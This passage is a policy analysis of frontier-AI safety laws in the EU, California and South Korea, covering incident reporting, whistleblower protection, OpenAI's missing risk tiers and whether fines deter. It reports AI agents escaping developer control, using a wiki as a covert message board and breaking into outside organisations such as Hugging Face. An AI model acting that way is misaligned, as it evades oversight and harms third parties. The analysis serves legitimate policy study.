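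South Korea's law is weaker still. It requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce risks and to have a system for monitoring safety incidents. If a company neglects these duties, the ministry must first investigate and order a correction, and can fine the company only if it disobeys the order.

### What regulators can now punish

The next table compares the EU and Californian laws with the nine safety duties. "Own standards" means a large developer must publish and follow an approach, but can decide how demanding that approach is.

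| Safety duty | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Test for dangerous capabilities | Required | Own standards |
| 2. Publish and follow a safety framework | Only in the voluntary code | Required |
| 3. Secure model weights | Required | Own standards |
| 4. Report serious incidents and near misses | Serious incidents only | A few kinds of incident, mostly after harm |
| 5. Admit outside evaluators | If the Commission demands access | Own standards |
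| 6. Supervise internal deployment | Disputed | Own standards, plus regular summaries to the state |
| 7. Keep the ability to stop a model | Not named | Not named |
| 8. Halt at a set risk level | If the Commission orders it | Only if the developer's framework promises it |
| 9. Protect staff who raise concerns | Under national whistleblower laws | Required for some staff |

The clearest gain is in testing. If a developer covered by the EU Act released a model without properly evaluating its risks, the Commission could fine it without waiting for an attack. The Commission would still have to show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, which is much easier than proving the state of mind that most crimes require.

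California's SB 53 fixes a weakness in consumer law by banning materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, whoever the audience is. A developer that lied about its pathogen tests in a document for researchers couldn't defend itself by arguing that no customer had read it. The ban doesn't cover statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, even if they were false.

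SB 53 protects fewer staff than it may appear to. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) criticises late amendments that reduced the number of people eligible. These changes included removing contractors, according to an analysis from the California Legislature. SB 53 has no state fine for retaliation, so employees have to sue. In court, though, once an employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

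Neither law requires reports of near misses. According to Schwab and colleagues, a 2026 comparison of the two laws by Gomez and colleagues also found no way to count related incidents together when each is too small to report. This matters because agents can escape dozens of times without any single escape doing serious damage.

### The EU's first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after it gained its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the requests went to more than 30 recipients, mostly companies that hadn't already been talking to the office informally.

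The duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay" soon became relevant to OpenAI. On September 5 the company confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but a spokesperson wouldn't say when the report had arrived. Cornelißen cites a report that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks. If so, the Commission may have a case against OpenAI for the delay alone.

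The Commission then began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacking incidents, in which agents had broken into outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission can fine a company that fails to answer or gives an incomplete or misleading answer.

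The Commission's legal position on the incidents themselves is less secure. Constantin reports that lawyers think the Act doesn't apply to testing because of its research exemption. The exemption covers work on a model before it goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that an experiment stops being laboratory work once the agents reach the open internet. If that argument fails, Europe's large fines may not apply to the incidents that have caused the most alarm.

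Four months without a fine is weak evidence that the Act doesn't work. Ofcom, which was enforcing a different law, hadn't reached even a provisional decision on Grok after nine months. The Commission normally talks to a company before ordering it to do anything, and it can make the company's promises binding. A case may therefore end with better safeguards and no fine. If talks fail, the Commission can restrict a model in the EU or have it withdrawn. Developers of models that were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

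### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

The most detailed allegation under SB 53 concerns OpenAI's framework. In a document published in May 2026, OpenAI promised to give each new model a risk tier, from one to three, in each of four categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It then released GPT-5.6 (first as a preview) and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, says OpenAI has broken the law at least three times.

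OpenAI says it is confident that it complied. It assessed the models under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, and gave Astra the highest rating for cyber risk. But the Midas Project points out that this policy has no assessment for loss of control.

The complaint looks fairly strong based on the published documents. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, but SB 53 also requires a large developer to publish summaries of the assessments its framework calls for, along with the results. The attorney general, who alone can seek the fine, doesn't appear to have brought a case over the missing tiers.

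OpenAI could have avoided the problem by promising less. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are." If a developer later weakens its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the change is at least public.

### Why California sued under older laws

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents. The first page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws, the Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, but doesn't mention SB 53, the state's frontier AI law.

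The state alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over about two and a half days, and that the company ignored or missed signs of their escape. It says OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control. It adds that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told reporters the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

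SB 53's reporting duty didn't cover the break-in, according to Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

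Lawmakers had narrowed these definitions on purpose. The California Legislature's list of amendments includes one that limits some categories of incident to those that cause harm. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and a broader bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, told Pho that settling for the narrower law was a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked the state to strengthen it a month after the break-in, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

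The lawsuit is good evidence that relying on older laws isn't the only cause of the gap. California had a dedicated law with its own penalties, but the trigger for those penalties was still wrong. The Unfair Competition Law allows fines of only $2,500 per violation, but a court might count thousands of violations. Under that law, a court can also order a company to change its conduct, while SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines.

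This case supports the view that existing law is enough, but the state sued only after the agents had attacked somebody, and it hasn't won yet. Getting evidence has also been hard. The complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

SB 53 can work together with older laws because one of its clauses makes its duties additional to theirs and doesn't limit existing remedies. Since the Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful practices, the state could in principle use that law to punish a breach of SB 53, perhaps even by a developer too small for SB 53's own fines. The clause also weakens an argument that the five developers being sued by the nonprofits could make, that SB 53 has already settled how California regulates frontier AI.

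### Would these fines deter anyone?

In the earlier example, a developer with Anthropic's revenue could gain about $780 million by ignoring a safety duty and releasing a model six weeks early, with an assumed 10% chance of having to pay.

| Law | Maximum fine | Time to earn it | Expected penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South Korea's AI act | $20,000 | 8 seconds | $2,000 |
| California SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 6.5 minutes | $100,000 |
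| EU AI Act | $2.43 billion | 11 days | $243 million |

California would have to prove 780 violations to take away the whole gain. Its legislature considered a maximum penalty of $10 million before cutting it to $1 million, but even $10 million would have been about an hour's revenue.

The EU AI Act's fine would deter the breach if the chance of paying it were above 32%. The threshold for the GDPR is lower, at 24%, because it allows larger fines, but the AI Act punishes the safety breach itself. The Commission's power to take a model off the European market may worry developers more than the fine.

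### The concealed test result again

When a developer conceals that an unreleased model can help people make a biological weapon, California's SB 53 does better than the older laws of the four countries. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes risk from a developer's own use of a model, and a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk, normally every three months. Leaving the result out of the summary could count as a misleading statement, which carries a fine of up to $1 million. An engineer who worked on such risks could report the concealment to the attorney general with legal protection.

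The state would then know about the danger, but SB 53 doesn't let it order the developer to stop using the model. The summaries are also confidential, so outside scientists couldn't check them.

The EU has stronger powers but might not be able to use them against a developer that keeps its most dangerous model to itself, because the Act's duties apply mainly to models on the European market. South Korea has a similar problem, since its act is aimed at companies that provide AI or use it in their products and services. Such a developer could therefore have its strongest duties in California, where the fine is trivial.

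### Giving an older law a new trigger

Governments can also add AI events to an older law's trigger, as Israel's anti-money-laundering authority did with deepfakes and India did with AI-assisted attacks.

This takes little time or money. Banks in Israel already have staff who file reports on suspicious payments, and the authority already has staff who read them. Neither country needed a general AI law, and a company that ignores the new trigger risks the penalties in the older law.

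But adding a new trigger for reporting doesn't extend the duty to more companies. The Israeli bank reports a customer who seems to be using a deepfake, but it doesn't know how the developer tested the model. India's duty helps most when the organisation under attack notices the intrusion and can tell that the attacker used AI.

A government would usually have to change both what triggers an older law and whom it covers to enforce a frontier developer's safety duties. Singapore, for example, could name a developer as an entity of special cybersecurity interest and require it to report any escape by its AI agents. The amendment would be short, but it would add AI-specific rules to the older law.

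### Cost, rigidity and duplication

The usual objections to dedicated laws are that they cost too much, go out of date and repeat existing requirements. The cost objection is weak for the largest developers. Schwab and colleagues review literature arguing that a company can sell the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork, which costs little compared with training the model. California also reserves its heavier duties for large developers. Independent audits will probably cost more than paperwork, and requirements to change the model itself could cost far more.

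A better objection is that these laws are too rigid. California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations could miss a dangerous model that a developer trained more efficiently. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027. The EU can also classify a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, even if it falls below the computing threshold. SB 53 also stays flexible by letting developers write their own frameworks, but this makes the law easy to satisfy with modest promises.

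Overlapping reporting rules are already a nuisance. From January, a developer whose model escaped its control and injured someone might have to report to California within 15 days, to New York within 72 hours and to the EU without undue delay, with each defining an incident differently. California can instead accept reports made under an equivalent federal standard, but Congress hasn't passed a comprehensive AI law. Barmann notes that OpenAI and Anthropic support the bill now before Congress.

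Politics may be a bigger obstacle than any of these. Schwab and colleagues summarise a critique by the policy researcher Anton Leicht, who argues that Europe has repeatedly delayed its AI Act and that enforcing it against frontier developers is politically fragile. A large fine could also start a trade dispute with the United States. The EU has postponed its rules on high-risk uses of AI to 2027 and 2028, but the Commission's powers over general-purpose models started on time.
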